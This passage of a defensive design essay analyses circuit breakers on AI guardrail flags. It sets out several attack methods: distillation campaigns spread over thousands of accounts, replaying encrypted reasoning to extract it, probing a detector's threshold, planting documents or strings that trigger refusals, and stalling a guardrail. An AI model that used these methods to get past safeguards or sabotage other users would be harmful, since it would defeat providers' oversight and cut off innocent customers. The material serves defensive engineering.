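Anthropic also disputes that the jailbreak was serious. It says that in its tests, many weaker models found the same software vulnerabilities, which would mean a low score on the first of its four criteria. Anthropic is judging its own product and had an interest in getting it back on sale. Its remedy was a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding.

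### Counting tripped tenants

The total number of flags is a poor basis for a vendor's automatic global trip, because normal variation can hide an attack. Suppose the 500 shops each send 10,000 requests a day and the guardrail wrongly flags 0.1% of them, or 5,000 a day in total. If these false flags were independent, the daily total would typically vary by about 70, and an attacker who added 300 would stand out. But real traffic changes with weekdays, sales and new customers. If the total therefore varies by about 10%, or 500 flags, the attacker's 300 fall within the normal range.

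If the vendor sets the limit at 6,500 flags a day and daily totals follow a normal distribution, the total would exceed the limit by chance about once every two years. An attacker who adds 300 flags in a day has only a 0.8% chance of tripping the breaker, and would have to add 1,500 for a 50% chance. However, if all 300 flags came from one account in quick succession, a user breaker would trip at the fifth flag.

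Counting tripped tenants works better. Suppose the vendor gives each shop a second counter with a limit of four flags an hour. If requests arrive evenly through the day, each shop has roughly a 0.1% chance of a false trip in any hour. That is about twelve false trips a day across the 500 shops, so a trip should only alert the vendor's staff and count toward the global rule, without disconnecting the shop. On average, 0.5 shops trip falsely each hour. If the trips are independent, the Poisson distribution gives a 0.017% chance of five or more in the same hour, which would happen about 1.5 times a year.

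This rule reacts when people try something at many shops at once, for instance after a trick has spread online and while the guardrail still blocks most versions of it. A single attacker at the bicycle shop can't trip it, because the rule counts that shop as one tenant however many flags it produces.

But the 1.5 false trips a year depend on the shops' mistakes being independent, and all 500 shops use the same guardrail. If an update makes it wrongly flag 1% of requests instead of 0.1%, about 300 shops would trip within an hour. Even a much smaller fault is enough to switch off the whole service:

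| Tripped tenants needed for a global trip | False global trips per year with a working guardrail | Chance of a false global trip in each hour if the guardrail's error rate doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 76% |
| 5 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 6 | 0.12 | 42% |

Raising the threshold from five tenants to six makes coincidences about twelve times rarer but offers little protection against a faulty update, so the vendor can't solve this problem by raising the threshold slightly.

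Providers have wrongly suspended accounts in batches before. OpenAI once reported on its status page that an issue had caused it to suspend some user accounts incorrectly. In vrbarros's thread *Suspended from Antigravity & Gemini Code Assist* on Google's developer forum, a reply to a suspended user announced a "system-wide automated unban for all affected accounts". Neither notice identifies a guardrail update as the cause, but both describe a shared fault affecting many accounts. The calculation that assumes independence leaves out such faults.

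A vendor can set the rule to alert an engineer instead of switching off the service. The engineer can check whether the guardrail changed that morning and whether the flagged messages resemble each other, then undo the update or block the wording. This delays the response to a real attack by some minutes, but the vendor avoids cutting off 500 shops because of its own mistake.

The rule also misses an attacker who sends one flagged message to each of 300 shops over a day, because one extra flag rarely brings a shop to its limit.

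## Attackers who spread their queries over many accounts

An attacker with enough accounts can avoid tripping any per-user breaker. The two limits from the earlier example, five flags in an hour and 20 in seven days, allow one account 19 flagged attempts a week, so 20,000 accounts can make 380,000. If the guardrail stops 199 of every 200 attempts, about another 1,900 succeed. The attacker can finish well within the week, because an account that makes four flagged attempts an hour uses up its 19 in just over four hours.

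Lowering the limit only partly helps. If the breaker tripped at two flags a week, the same accounts could still make 20,000 flagged attempts each week, one per account. An ordinary user, who averages 1.4 wrong flags a week, would trip it in 41% of weeks.

### The campaigns of 2026

Networks of this size exist, according to the companies they target. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The accounts made over 16 million exchanges, an average of about 670 each. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and it says the companies used proxy services that resell access. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. It replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

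The number of exchanges per account varied widely around the average of 670. Anthropic attributes 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot, made through "hundreds" of accounts, for an average of at least 3,400 each. A cap on each account's volume might have caught those. DeepSeek's accounts made only 150,000 exchanges in total, but they had identical patterns and coordinated timing, which Anthropic interprets as an attempt to balance the load between them.

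Campaigns that the companies disclosed later in the year spread their requests more thinly:

| Campaign | Accounts | Requests | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies distilling Claude, disclosed in February | about 24,000 | over 16 million | 670 |
| Moonshot passing its customers' requests to Claude, over ten days | 5,380 | almost 300,000 | 56 |
| Attempts to extract OpenAI's hidden reasoning, 24 and 25 July | over 4,000 | 16,000 | under 4 |

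The second row comes from a September report by Anthropic, which Tom's Hardware summarises in *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. These requests would have been especially hard to recognise individually, because Moonshot's own customers had written them and each account sent fewer than six a day.

The July campaign is the worst case for a breaker that counts flags per user. Even if a guardrail had flagged all 16,000 requests, the average user would have received fewer than four flags in two days. That is below the support assistant's original limit of five in ten minutes and far below a limit of 20 in a week.

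The accusations come from companies that compete with the accused, and Anthropic also uses its February post to argue for export controls on chips. Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from industry partners. OpenAI attributes a core cluster of the July activity to people associated with Moonshot but isn't sure that a single actor was behind all of it. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) points out that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the attribution. Tom's Hardware reports that Moonshot denied in July that it had created its Kimi K3 model by distillation. How the attackers divided requests among the accounts matters more for designing a breaker than who they were, and a provider can observe that division directly.

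The US government agrees with the companies. A White House memorandum of April 2026, cited in a report on Chinese AI by the think tank CNAS (2026), also reported deliberate "industrial-scale" campaigns, mainly from China. In September, the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI published a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies that Anthropic had named. It describes billions of tokens taken since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

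Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release that model until late September 2025. The advisory is therefore better evidence of how the campaigns work than of exactly who copied what from which model.

It describes how the companies send requests through the providers' own interfaces, through cloud platforms and through intermediaries that strip out information about the user. If a provider blocks one route, software automatically switches to another, so a breaker that covers only one route is unlikely to stop them.

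### How providers and governments have responded

OpenAI says the July activity began in the first week of the month. The attackers wanted what OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* calls protected reasoning, the record of intermediate steps a model produces before it answers. This record is valuable for training another model, so OpenAI hides it. OpenAI sends the customer's software an encrypted copy, and the software returns it with the next request so that OpenAI doesn't have to store it. The attackers copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and asked the model there to write it out in plain text.

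A guardrail can flag this method because few customers have a reason to ask a model to decrypt and transcribe its hidden reasoning, whereas an ordinary distillation prompt looks like a customer's question. Investigators can also search for the same pattern elsewhere, which is apparently how OpenAI got from 4,000 users to a wider cluster. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that OpenAI found related prompts from more than 15,000 users and had stopped the whole cluster by 28 July, three days after the busiest period but about four weeks after the first requests. OpenAI hasn't said how many of the attempts succeeded.

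OpenAI banned or restricted fraudulent accounts, tightened its sign-up process and added a check that holds back an answer if it might expose reasoning. It also closed a pathway that let someone holding another user's encrypted reasoning replay it and recover its contents. That repair may have mattered more than the bans, which each stop only one account, because it works equally well against one account or 15,000. Independent researchers had demonstrated a related attack on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, in which a weaker model wrote out a stronger model's reasoning. Tom's Hardware reports that the researchers could no longer carry it out after the companies responded.

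On 12 October, Anthropic estimated that its measures had cut the number of reasoning tokens distillers extract by about 90% to 99%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Anthropic controls how reasoning can move between accounts, uses a two-stage classifier to block attempts to extract it, and imposes bans, usage caps and charges for blocked requests on persistent abusers, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after a campaign began.

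The estimate is Anthropic's own, and nobody outside the company has audited it. The range is wide, since a 90% reduction leaves ten times as much distillation as a 99% reduction. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* notes that Anthropic measures only its own platform, so distillers may have moved to other providers. If attackers have found accounts and wordings that Anthropic doesn't recognise, it may not count what they extract, and better disguise could be mistaken for a reduction. Anthropic acknowledges that it doesn't know how long the measures will work against new techniques.

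A 99% cut in stolen reasoning doesn't mean that stolen capability falls by 99%, because the figure doesn't cover ordinary answers, which distillers can also train on. It is uncertain how much they lose without the reasoning. OpenAI trained two copies of the same student model, one on a stronger model's exact reasoning and the other on what users normally see, including summaries of the reasoning. OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) explains that the copy trained on the exact reasoning usually did better at first. After further training, it stayed ahead only when both copies could use the largest amount of computation tested.

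OpenAI published that experiment on 20 November with new figures on its defences. *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, automated attacks recovered reasoning from an earlier prompt 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. If the 0.2% held for every attempt, 380,000 attempts would yield 760 successes, which is very few for a company that needs millions of training examples. The real number would probably be lower, because an automated attack in the tests may take several requests.

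Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week and passes identifying details to other providers. The joint advisory recommends such sharing because a network that spreads its requests over several companies may look small to each of them. It also advises providers to watch for subscriptions with unusually heavy use, new accounts that immediately use as much as they can, and request rates more typical of a large business. Providers watching for these signs could catch a subscription shared by a whole team of developers, but they would miss the users in the July campaign, who averaged about two extraction requests a day.

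The agencies' remaining recommendation is to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers so that the answers are less useful to them. Anthropic tried something similar on requests about developing frontier models and gave it up within a day of launching Claude Fable 5. The advisory mentions that the Chinese companies run sophisticated quality checks to detect such countermeasures, so a distiller may notice the altered answers and switch accounts. An innocent customer who gets altered answers by mistake has no such checks and may rely on a bad answer.

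### Research on linking queries

Much of the research on recognising related queries comes from attacks on image classifiers, programs that label pictures. For example, an attacker might want to alter a photo of a stop sign so that the program mislabels it but people don't notice the change. An attacker who can't see the program's inner workings sends thousands of slightly different versions and watches how the output changes. The series looks suspicious even though no single picture does.

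*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed keeping a history of the pictures each account submits. A neural network turns every picture into an embedding, and the detector calculates the average distance from a new picture to the 50 most similar earlier ones. If the average is too small, the provider cancels the account. The paper also introduced query blinding, a way to defeat such detectors in which the attacker disguises each picture and works out from the model's answer what the original would have produced.

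Using several accounts is an easier way to evade the detector. It needs 50 earlier pictures for comparison, so an attacker can switch to a new account after every 50. An attack that takes 10,000 pictures would need 200 accounts, which is 1% of the proxy network that Anthropic described.

*Blacklight*, by Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), closes this gap by comparing each picture with earlier ones from all accounts, so opening another account doesn't help the attacker. For speed, it rounds off the colour values, cuts the picture into overlapping pieces and converts each piece into a short code. It keeps 50 codes per picture and rejects a new picture if about half its codes match those of any earlier picture. Blacklight detected all eight attacks in the researchers' tests, often after a handful of queries.

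Feng, Hooda and colleagues broke this kind of defence in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks* (2023). The attacker sends pictures that differ by smaller and smaller amounts until one is rejected, which reveals roughly how similar two pictures can be before the defence rejects them. The rest of the attack keeps its steps just large enough to avoid rejection. This method raised the success rates of six well-known attacks from almost zero to almost 100% on several sets of images, against Blacklight and other defences.

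A provider can make that measurement harder by delaying the suspension. It could record the similarity, answer normally and suspend the accounts a day later, when the attacker can no longer tell which picture caused it. That delay is acceptable against a long distillation campaign, but not against someone trying to extract the system prompt.

Most of these tests used images, and text differs in two ways that favour the attacker. Innocent people rarely send almost identical photographs, but thousands of shoppers ask where their parcel is, so a store of every message would be full of harmless matches. An attacker can also have another language model rewrite a prompt from scratch, whereas an image attack depends on changes small enough to measure.

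The vendor can deal with the harmless matches by comparing only flagged messages. That would expose an attacker who sends one flagged message to each of 300 shops, which a count of tripped tenants would miss. If the 300 messages are nearly identical, they stand out among the shops' 5,000 or so wrong flags a day, which cover many subjects. This works only if the guardrail flags the attacker's messages. If the attacker rewords each message, the vendor would have to compare them by meaning, which would also group honest shoppers whose similar questions the guardrail had wrongly flagged.

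Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), study attackers whose messages needn't resemble each other. The attacker splits a dangerous task into small, harmless-looking questions and asks each in a separate conversation. The researchers found this effective and proposed defences that track a user's queries over time. But if the questions also come from separate accounts, the provider has to work out which accounts belong together before it can recognise the task.

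The detectors from 2026 don't solve this problem either. AdvGuard links messages only within one session, so a second account starts with a clean record. The batch detector by Liu, Guo and Dong ignores accounts, but it is reliable only when an attack makes up a fair share of the batch. Suppose a provider handles 10 million requests a day and a campaign of 16 million arrives evenly over 100 days (both the traffic and the duration are assumed). The campaign then makes up 1.6% of the traffic, or 24 queries in a batch of 1,500. The detector missed 41% of test batches that contained 75 attack queries. A rise in alarms over thousands of batches might still indicate an attack, but it wouldn't identify who was behind it. If the provider could first separate out the suspect accounts, the attack might fill most of a batch and be easy to detect.

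### A breaker for linked accounts

A cluster breaker groups accounts that seem to have the same operator and counts their flags together. Anthropic has built tools that detect coordinated activity across large numbers of accounts, and it noticed shared payment methods and synchronised timing in the DeepSeek campaign. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has explained how it scores such links, but the sequential test from the section on trip conditions suggests a method. For each signal that two accounts share, the program adds the logarithm of how much more common the match is among accounts of one attacker than among unrelated accounts. With assumed rates, the points might be:

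| What two accounts share | Accounts of one attacker | Unrelated accounts | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment card | 30% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 12.6 |
| Network address | 20% | 1 in 10,000 | 7.6 |
| Nearly identical flagged prompts within an hour | 40% | 1 in 1,000 | 6.0 |
| Sign-up within the same ten minutes | 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 4.6 |

The number of possible pairs determines how many points a link needs. Among 2 million accounts there are about 2 trillion pairs. If one attacker controls 20,000 of the accounts, about 200 million pairs belong to that attacker, or one in 10,000. For a link to be right 99 times in 100, the evidence has to be a million times more probable for an attacker's pair than for other pairs, which takes 13.8 points. A shared card alone falls just short, but a shared card and similar prompts together score 18.6.

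Smaller networks are harder to find. An attacker with 200 accounts creates only about 20,000 of the 2 trillion pairs, so the same reliability requires 23 points, and a shared card plus similar prompts no longer reaches that total.

The larger danger is adding up signals as if they were independent. A design agency might buy accounts for its 70 employees, who share a company card and an office network and all sign up during the same training session. Any two of their accounts would score 24.8 points, more than many pairs of accounts in a real attack. If both employees also paste in the agency's standard prompt and the guardrail wrongly flags it, the score rises to 30.8. A shared network address can be even weaker evidence on mobile phones, because an operator may route thousands of customers through one address.

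The vendor can reduce such mistakes by treating signals that usually occur together as one, and by letting companies register their staff as a single organisation. It should use links between accounts only to decide which accounts' flags to add together. Links alone shouldn't trip the breaker, because the users may simply share an office.

Resellers are harder to handle. A legitimate gateway forwards requests from many developers, perhaps from the same servers and under one payment account, so its customers look like a single operator. One company does control the access, but linking the requests to it doesn't identify the people who wrote the prompts. An identifier for each end user would be the obvious way to tell them apart, but the advisory warns that some intermediaries automatically disguise information about users. In the network of 20,000 accounts that Anthropic described, the proxy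 deliberately mixed in unrelated customers. A provider that cuts off such a network also cuts off people who may believe they bought ordinary access.

If account A matches B, and B matches C, a simple program puts all three in one cluster. A single wrong link can therefore join the design agency to a network of 15,000 fraudulent accounts. At an error rate of 1%, a cluster with thousands of links will contain dozens of wrong ones. The vendor can require an account to match several members of a cluster before adding it, but will then miss accounts with few links to a real network.

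As with a large tenant, the limit has to grow with the size of the cluster. The agency's 70 employees, at 0.2 wrong flags each a day, would together average 14, and a limit of 35 would give about 1.7 false trips per million days.

For 20,000 accounts, innocent use would produce about 28,000 wrong flags a week, so a limit of roughly 29,000 would leave enough room for chance. In practice the vendor would want a wider margin, since wrong flags aren't fully independent. With 19 flags each, the attacker's accounts stay within their individual limits, but their total of 380,000 is 13 times the cluster's limit. If the vendor has linked the whole network, the cluster breaker cuts the attacker from 380,000 flagged attempts a week to about 29,000.

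That is still a lot, but the vendor can make the full allowance expensive to use. The figure is based on every account sending 200 requests a day. If the vendor instead calculates the allowance from the actual number of requests, an attacker who wants all of it has to send about 28 million requests a week, nearly all of them harmless. At an assumed fifth of a cent per request, that costs $56,000 a week. An attacker who leaves out the harmless requests trips the breaker much sooner.

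The calculation fails if the vendor finds only part of the network. Suppose the attacker splits the 20,000 accounts into 400 groups of 50 and gives each group its own card, network address and prompt wording. The program might find every group without connecting the groups to each other. Each group would then reach its own limit, and the attacker would lose 50 accounts at a time and replace them. If the program links no accounts, the attacker is back to 380,000.

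### Raising the price of an account

Identity checks would make it more expensive for an attacker to replace banned accounts. Suppose an account costs $1 with a throwaway email address and $50 with a verified identity, including any payment to the person whose name is used. The 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's February disclosure would then have cost $24,000 with throwaway addresses and $1.2 million with verified identities. Over their 16 million exchanges, the cost per exchange would rise from 0.15 cents to 7.5 cents, and a company training a large model can probably afford that.

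In the July campaign against OpenAI, each user sent fewer than four of the suspicious requests. At those prices, each request would have cost at least 25 cents with cheap accounts and at least $12.50 with verified ones. Identity checks therefore add the most to the cost of each request when an attacker sends only a few from each account, and strict per-account limits force attackers to do that. Strict limits gain a vendor little if sign-up is free, because the attacker can open more accounts.

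The price of an account also matters only if accounts don't last. If a $50 account makes 19 flagged attempts a week for ten weeks, each attempt costs 26 cents. If the vendor bans the account after the first 19, each costs $2.63. Quick bans, such as those Anthropic reports, therefore raise the price of an attempt, as a stricter check does.

Attackers can avoid a strict sign-up check if another type of account is easier to get. Anthropic says attackers most often exploited its educational accounts, its programmes for security researchers and its offers for start-ups, and it has tightened verification for all of them. A sign-up check also doesn't identify people who use an account after someone else has bought it. The advisory describes companies buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers.

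Another approach is to make new accounts less useful. Software that calls Claude can normally edit earlier parts of a conversation before sending the next request, which has legitimate uses but can also help attackers extract reasoning. Under Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, new accounts on several recent models can't edit the context around a record of reasoning, and on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 the restriction applies to every account. An attacker can wait out a rule that covers only new accounts, or may be able to buy an older account that is exempt. Extending the rule to everyone prevents this but also affects long-standing customers, some of whom have had to rewrite their software.

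The bicycle shop can't ask everyone for identification before answering a question about tyres, but the vendor could require it only after a cluster breaker trips. Suppose the program links 15,000 accounts and 100 of them belong to innocent people. Instead of suspending all 15,000, the vendor could pause them and restore each one after its owner verifies a card or an identity document. If each verification cost the attacker $50, restoring the other 14,900 accounts would cost $745,000, whereas asking three harmless questions from each account after a cooldown would cost little. Most of the 100 innocent people would lose a few minutes, but those who have no card or don't want to show a document in a shop's chat window would lose access to the chat.

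## Trips caused by innocent traffic or by saboteurs

A wrong flag from a guardrail normally blocks one answer for one person, but when wrong flags trip a breaker, everyone in its scope loses every answer until the cooldown ends. Suppose the breaker trips at five flags and stays open for an hour, and requests arrive evenly through the day. At the traffic assumed earlier, a false trip blocks about 8 answers for a user with 200 requests a day and about 417 for a shop with 10,000. If the breaker covers all 500 shops, it blocks about 208,000 answers, or more than 40,000 for each wrong flag.

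If the guardrail's false flags were independent of each other, they would rarely trip a breaker whose limit suits the user. Most false trips therefore probably come from software repeating one mistake, or from a person whose ordinary work keeps triggering the guardrail.

### One mistake that repeats

Programs often resend a failed request automatically. If the bicycle shop's chat retries four times, a shopper's single wrongly blocked question produces five flags within seconds and trips the support assistant's breaker.

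Some providers encourage such retries. Anthropic offers a fallback to another Claude model after a refusal. AWS, which also sells access to Claude, offers a credit for the retry if it matches the original request and arrives within five minutes. If the second model's classifier also refuses, the same question produces a second flag.

Chat software also resends the earlier conversation with each new message, because the model doesn't remember it. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* warns that if a refused message stays in the conversation, Claude will keep refusing. A shopper who asks one wrongly flagged question and then four about tyres could therefore be flagged five times. The breaker might never close for that conversation, because the half-open trial every thirty minutes would resend the same history and fail. Developers have to remove the refused message, and Anthropic's *Streaming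 refusals*, a newer version of the page, says they can also rephrase it or clear the whole history.

A change to the prompt template, the fixed text that the vendor's software wraps around each question, can do the same to every shop at once. If the vendor adds a line telling the model not to reveal its instructions, and the guardrail misclassifies that line as an attempt to extract them, every request gets flagged. At 10,000 requests a day, each shop sends about seven a minute, so all 500 shops would reach a limit of four flags in under a minute. A faulty guardrail update can have a similar effect, as in the earlier example where about 300 shops tripped.

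In a load test, engineers send artificial traffic to find out how much a service can handle, often by replaying a small set of prompts. In a hypothetical test that replays a set of 100 prompts 1,000 times, if the guardrail wrongly flags one of the prompts, the breaker counts 1,000 triggers, as it would for a very persistent attacker.

### Azure customers who lost a whole service

On Microsoft's Azure cloud, a resource is a customer's own instance of a service. If Microsoft blocks it, every product that depends on it stops working. Several Azure OpenAI customers have reported a 403 ("forbidden") error with a message that their resource was "temporarily blocked" because of behaviour that might break the content policy.

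*AzureOpenAI Error* (Vidibor, 2025) describes a customer who was load-testing a product the day before its launch. The customer reports that production traffic stopped, even though Microsoft had already raised the account's quotas and content filtering was fully off. About two hours later, a Microsoft moderator replied that automatic monitoring typically triggers these blocks, even when the use is legitimate. The moderator called this "a known behavior" that had affected other customers testing before big launches, and advised opening a support ticket. If the launch couldn't wait, the moderator suggested considering buying from OpenAI directly or using Google's Gemini.

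Microsoft's documentation describes a review and an email before a suspension, but this case suggests that a temporary block can come first. Turning off the content filter didn't turn off the monitoring, so the customer probably got no refusals that would have warned of the block.

Earlier the same day, *OpenAI Access Blocked* (Nell, 2025) reported the same error during prompt testing. Nearly three weeks later, Microsoft staff wrote that the product group had unblocked the account and improved the content filtering, and that prompts that used to cause filter errors now worked. This suggests the filter was at fault, though the staff didn't say what had changed.

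Specialist work may have caused two other blocks. In *unexpected OpenAI API Resource Block*, Alvarez (2025) describes running a platform where medical students may upload study material with explicit medical terms. Alvarez had expected Azure to deny a problematic request "rather than block our entire resource", and got only an AI-generated reply. In *Temporary Block on Azure OpenAI Resource*, 崔 (2024) describes working on films and screenplays. A Microsoft moderator advised 崔 to explain the project and ask for a review. Neither customer knew which requests had caused the block.

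A "temporary" block doesn't necessarily end by itself. In the May 2026 case mentioned earlier, Le had been unable to deploy any model for several days after running a small batch of requests (*Azure AI Foundry*, 2026). Microsoft's product group said through a moderator that the block was intentional and that repeated or very frequent requests could cause one. Changing settings wouldn't lift it, so Le had to appeal. In *Azure API error 403*, another customer found that redeploying the model sometimes helped, but only for a few messages.

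These blocks may also come in waves. Xu (2024) posted the error on 30 October in *azure openai Your resource has been temporarily blocked*, and Ding (2024) reported it on 19 November in *Unexpected Resource Block*, for every model the company used. At least four more threads appeared in between, including the one from 崔. A filter change, a new error message or more customers could explain the timing. One person who replied to Xu had already moved to OpenRouter, which resells access to many models, and was paying slightly more.

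These reports come from individuals who believed they had done nothing wrong, but a customer who had broken the rules could write the same post. They don't show how often Microsoft blocks innocent customers. The staff replies are better evidence of how the blocks work, because Microsoft gains nothing by admitting that load tests can trigger them.

### Making the guardrail fire on somebody else

A saboteur wants the guardrail to fire, so sabotage is much easier than extraction, which requires wording that gets past the guardrail. A better guardrail makes sabotage more reliable. Counting flags per user may not prevent this, even though a stranger can't type into someone else's chat, because a request usually also contains text from a template, and often from documents, emails or web pages that other people wrote.

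In *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025) tested attacks in which the attacker can alter the template on a user's computer, for example through a software flaw or by offering a doctored template for download. The attacker inserts a short text that looks meaningless or harmless but makes the guardrail reject whatever the user asks. With full access to the guardrail's internals, their program found texts of about 30 characters that made Llama Guard 3, an open guardrail from Meta, reject over 97% of harmless requests.

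The attack was much weaker without that access. It made GPT-4o refuse only 12% to 15.5% of requests, and texts developed on Llama Guard 3 worked on GPT-4o 0.7% of the time. These models are old now. The two defences tested against the version with access reduced its success, but they left the guardrail catching fewer than 30% of harmful requests and wrongly flagging more than 10% of harmless ones.

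Zhang and colleagues measured single refusals, but a breaker would turn a weak attack that causes occasional refusals into an outage. Without a breaker, a user under the 15.5% attack still gets answers to about 85 of every 100 requests. With a breaker that counts the model's refusals and trips at five a day, the user loses access at about the 32nd request.

A saboteur can plant text in a document store without access to anyone's computer. In *Hoist with His Own Petard*, Suo, Shang and colleagues (2025) added documents that combined a likely question, so that the search would find them, with an openly dangerous request, so that the model would refuse to answer. When the attacker knew nothing about the search software, GPT-4 refused 25% to 79% of the targeted questions, depending on the collection.

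That method no longer works well. Li, Wang and colleagues repeated it on GPT-5.2 in *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (2026), and it blocked only 2% to 5.6% of questions. Their own method plants a document that presents the subject of the question as dangerous or legally restricted, so the model refuses without being instructed to. They developed the documents on a different model, without querying GPT-5.2, and GPT-5.2 still refused 68.5% to 94.5% of the questions. When a filter screened new documents for hidden instructions, the rate was still 68% to 76%.

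The attacker needs one document for each question, but many of a shop's customers ask the same questions. If the assistant searches product reviews, a competitor could post one that targets the question of which tyre fits a popular bicycle. Whether this trips a breaker depends on what the breaker counts. Li and colleagues measured the model's refusals, which a separate guardrail may not flag. A vendor who counts refusals to catch someone extracting a memorised book therefore also gives saboteurs a way to trip the breaker.

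One example from outside the laboratory is a fixed string of characters that made Claude refuse, which Anthropic published so that developers could test how their software handled refusals. Frichette's *Claude Magic String Denial of Service* explains that the string also worked when it arrived in a document, a support ticket or a tool's output, and that it kept causing refusals as long as it stayed in the conversation. Anthropic had stopped this behaviour by May 2026.

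*The Refusal String Attack* (clawtom, 2026), a post written in the voice of an AI agent, reports that somebody put a string that triggers refusals on the agent's Wikipedia talk page, and that every scheduled visit to the page then ended the session. If a breaker had been set to trip after five flags, the fifth visit would have cut off the agent's other work too. In *Blocking Claude*, the website owner aphyr got the string to end conversations in which Claude read a test page, but only with certain formatting. Claude also often read a stored copy of a page instead of fetching the current one, so a planted string didn't always take effect immediately.

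Some people may want to stop a check on their own material. Olejnik, a security researcher, gives the example of an automated review of submitted documents or code, which can end before the checks run if a submission contains a string that triggers the guardrail. A breaker makes this worse if it then shuts off review for everyone's submissions, or if the surrounding software approves whatever wasn't reviewed.

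If an assistant reads a user's email, anyone who knows the address could sabotage it. Five emails with text that the guardrail is sure to flag could trip the user's breaker before the user opens any of them.

A saboteur can also stall the guardrail without triggering a flag. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted text that imitates a safety analysis to make a guardrail built on a language model write far longer assessments. Texts developed on one open model increased the output of eight others 13- to 63-fold. In the worst of their tests with complete agents, the delay grew 148-fold, which would turn a two-second check into one of almost five minutes. Other agents that shared the guardrail also had to wait.

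Zhou and colleagues point out that a time limit doesn't fully solve this. If the software lets a request through when time runs out, the attacker has bypassed the guardrail, and if it blocks the request, innocent users lose service. Counting these timeouts as flags would also trip the breaker. cdot65's software from the first section stops calling the scanner after five failures. If it counts timeouts as failures, the same attack could switch off the guardrail for everyone for a minute.

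A malicious end user can also trip a breaker without planted text, by sending messages that get flagged. Suppose a shop's tenant breaker trips at 28 flags a day, and the shop gets about ten wrong flags on a normal day. A competitor can then shut the chat for all 4,000 shoppers by adding 18 flagged messages. Five accounts can send that many without any account reaching its own limit of five flags.

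Saboteurs may also be able to trigger providers' blocks. In the forum post *Despite Double Moderation, My OpenAI Account Got Suspended*, the operator of some free text tools lost an OpenAI account despite using a word filter, OpenAI's moderation tool and limits for each network address. The operator wondered whether a few bad users were responsible. Other forum members blamed the free, anonymous access, but nobody confirmed the cause.

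### What account lockout can and can't teach

Login systems have long had a similar problem. If a website locks an account after a few wrong passwords, anyone who knows the username can lock out the owner. Automatic lockouts are usually temporary because of this danger, according to the explanation of a US government requirement reproduced in CSF Tools' *Unsuccessful Logon Attempts*.

OWASP's *2.2.1 Anti-automation controls are effective at attacks*, from an older edition of its security standard, lists lockout attacks alongside password guessing. It recommends temporary lockouts, CAPTCHAs (puzzles that are hard for programs), increasing delays, and checks of the user's location or device. It allows at most 100 failed attempts per hour on one account.

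The current *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from NIST, the US standards agency, allow at most 100 consecutive failures with one password or other means of logging in, after which the system must disable it. NIST chose 100 to balance the chance of a correct guess against the trouble of recovering an account. A hundred guesses at a random six-digit code have a one in 10,000 chance of success. NIST also recommends clearing the count after a successful login, to make it harder to lock out the owner.

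A login system can safely clear its count of failed attempts after a successful login, because the login is evidence that the person owns the account. A harmless question about tyres gives no such evidence about the person asking it, so the support assistant's breaker can't use this reset, which is the most useful part of the login rule.

A system can tell exactly whether a password is wrong, but a guardrail flag is a classifier's guess about what a message means. Someone who carefully types the right password gets in, while a toxicologist can word a legitimate question carefully and still be flagged.

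Face and fingerprint recognition is a closer comparison, because it can reject the right person. NIST recommends that this happen in fewer than 5% of attempts. It allows five consecutive failures, or ten if the system can detect fakes such as a photograph, and then requires a wait of at least 30 seconds before each further attempt. After 50 failures in total, or 100 if it can detect fakes, the system must turn the method off and offer another one that the user has already set up.

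If 5% of login attempts failed by mistake and the errors were independent, the right person would fail five times in a row only once in about 3.2 million series of five attempts. The toxicologist also has 5% of requests wrongly flagged but reaches five flags on 97% of days, because the breaker doesn't reset its count after an unflagged request. Offering another way to log in doesn't help either, because it only confirms who the toxicologist is, and the vendor wants to know what they intend to do with the answers.

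The breaker is harder for a saboteur to trip than a login lockout, because anyone can type a wrong password for somebody else's account, but they have to get into the account to send a chat message from it. The vendor loses this advantage if it counts flags on documents and emails against the person using the assistant.

### Charging each flag to its source

A vendor can prevent many accidental trips with fairly simple precautions, though each gives an attacker something to work with:

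| Cause | Remedy | What it lets an attacker do |
|---|---|---|
| Load test | Use a separate account with its own breaker and no real documents | Steal the test key and study the guardrail without tripping the live breaker |
| New template | Check it with the guardrail before release, then exempt that exact text | Hide instructions in the exempt text, if they can edit it |
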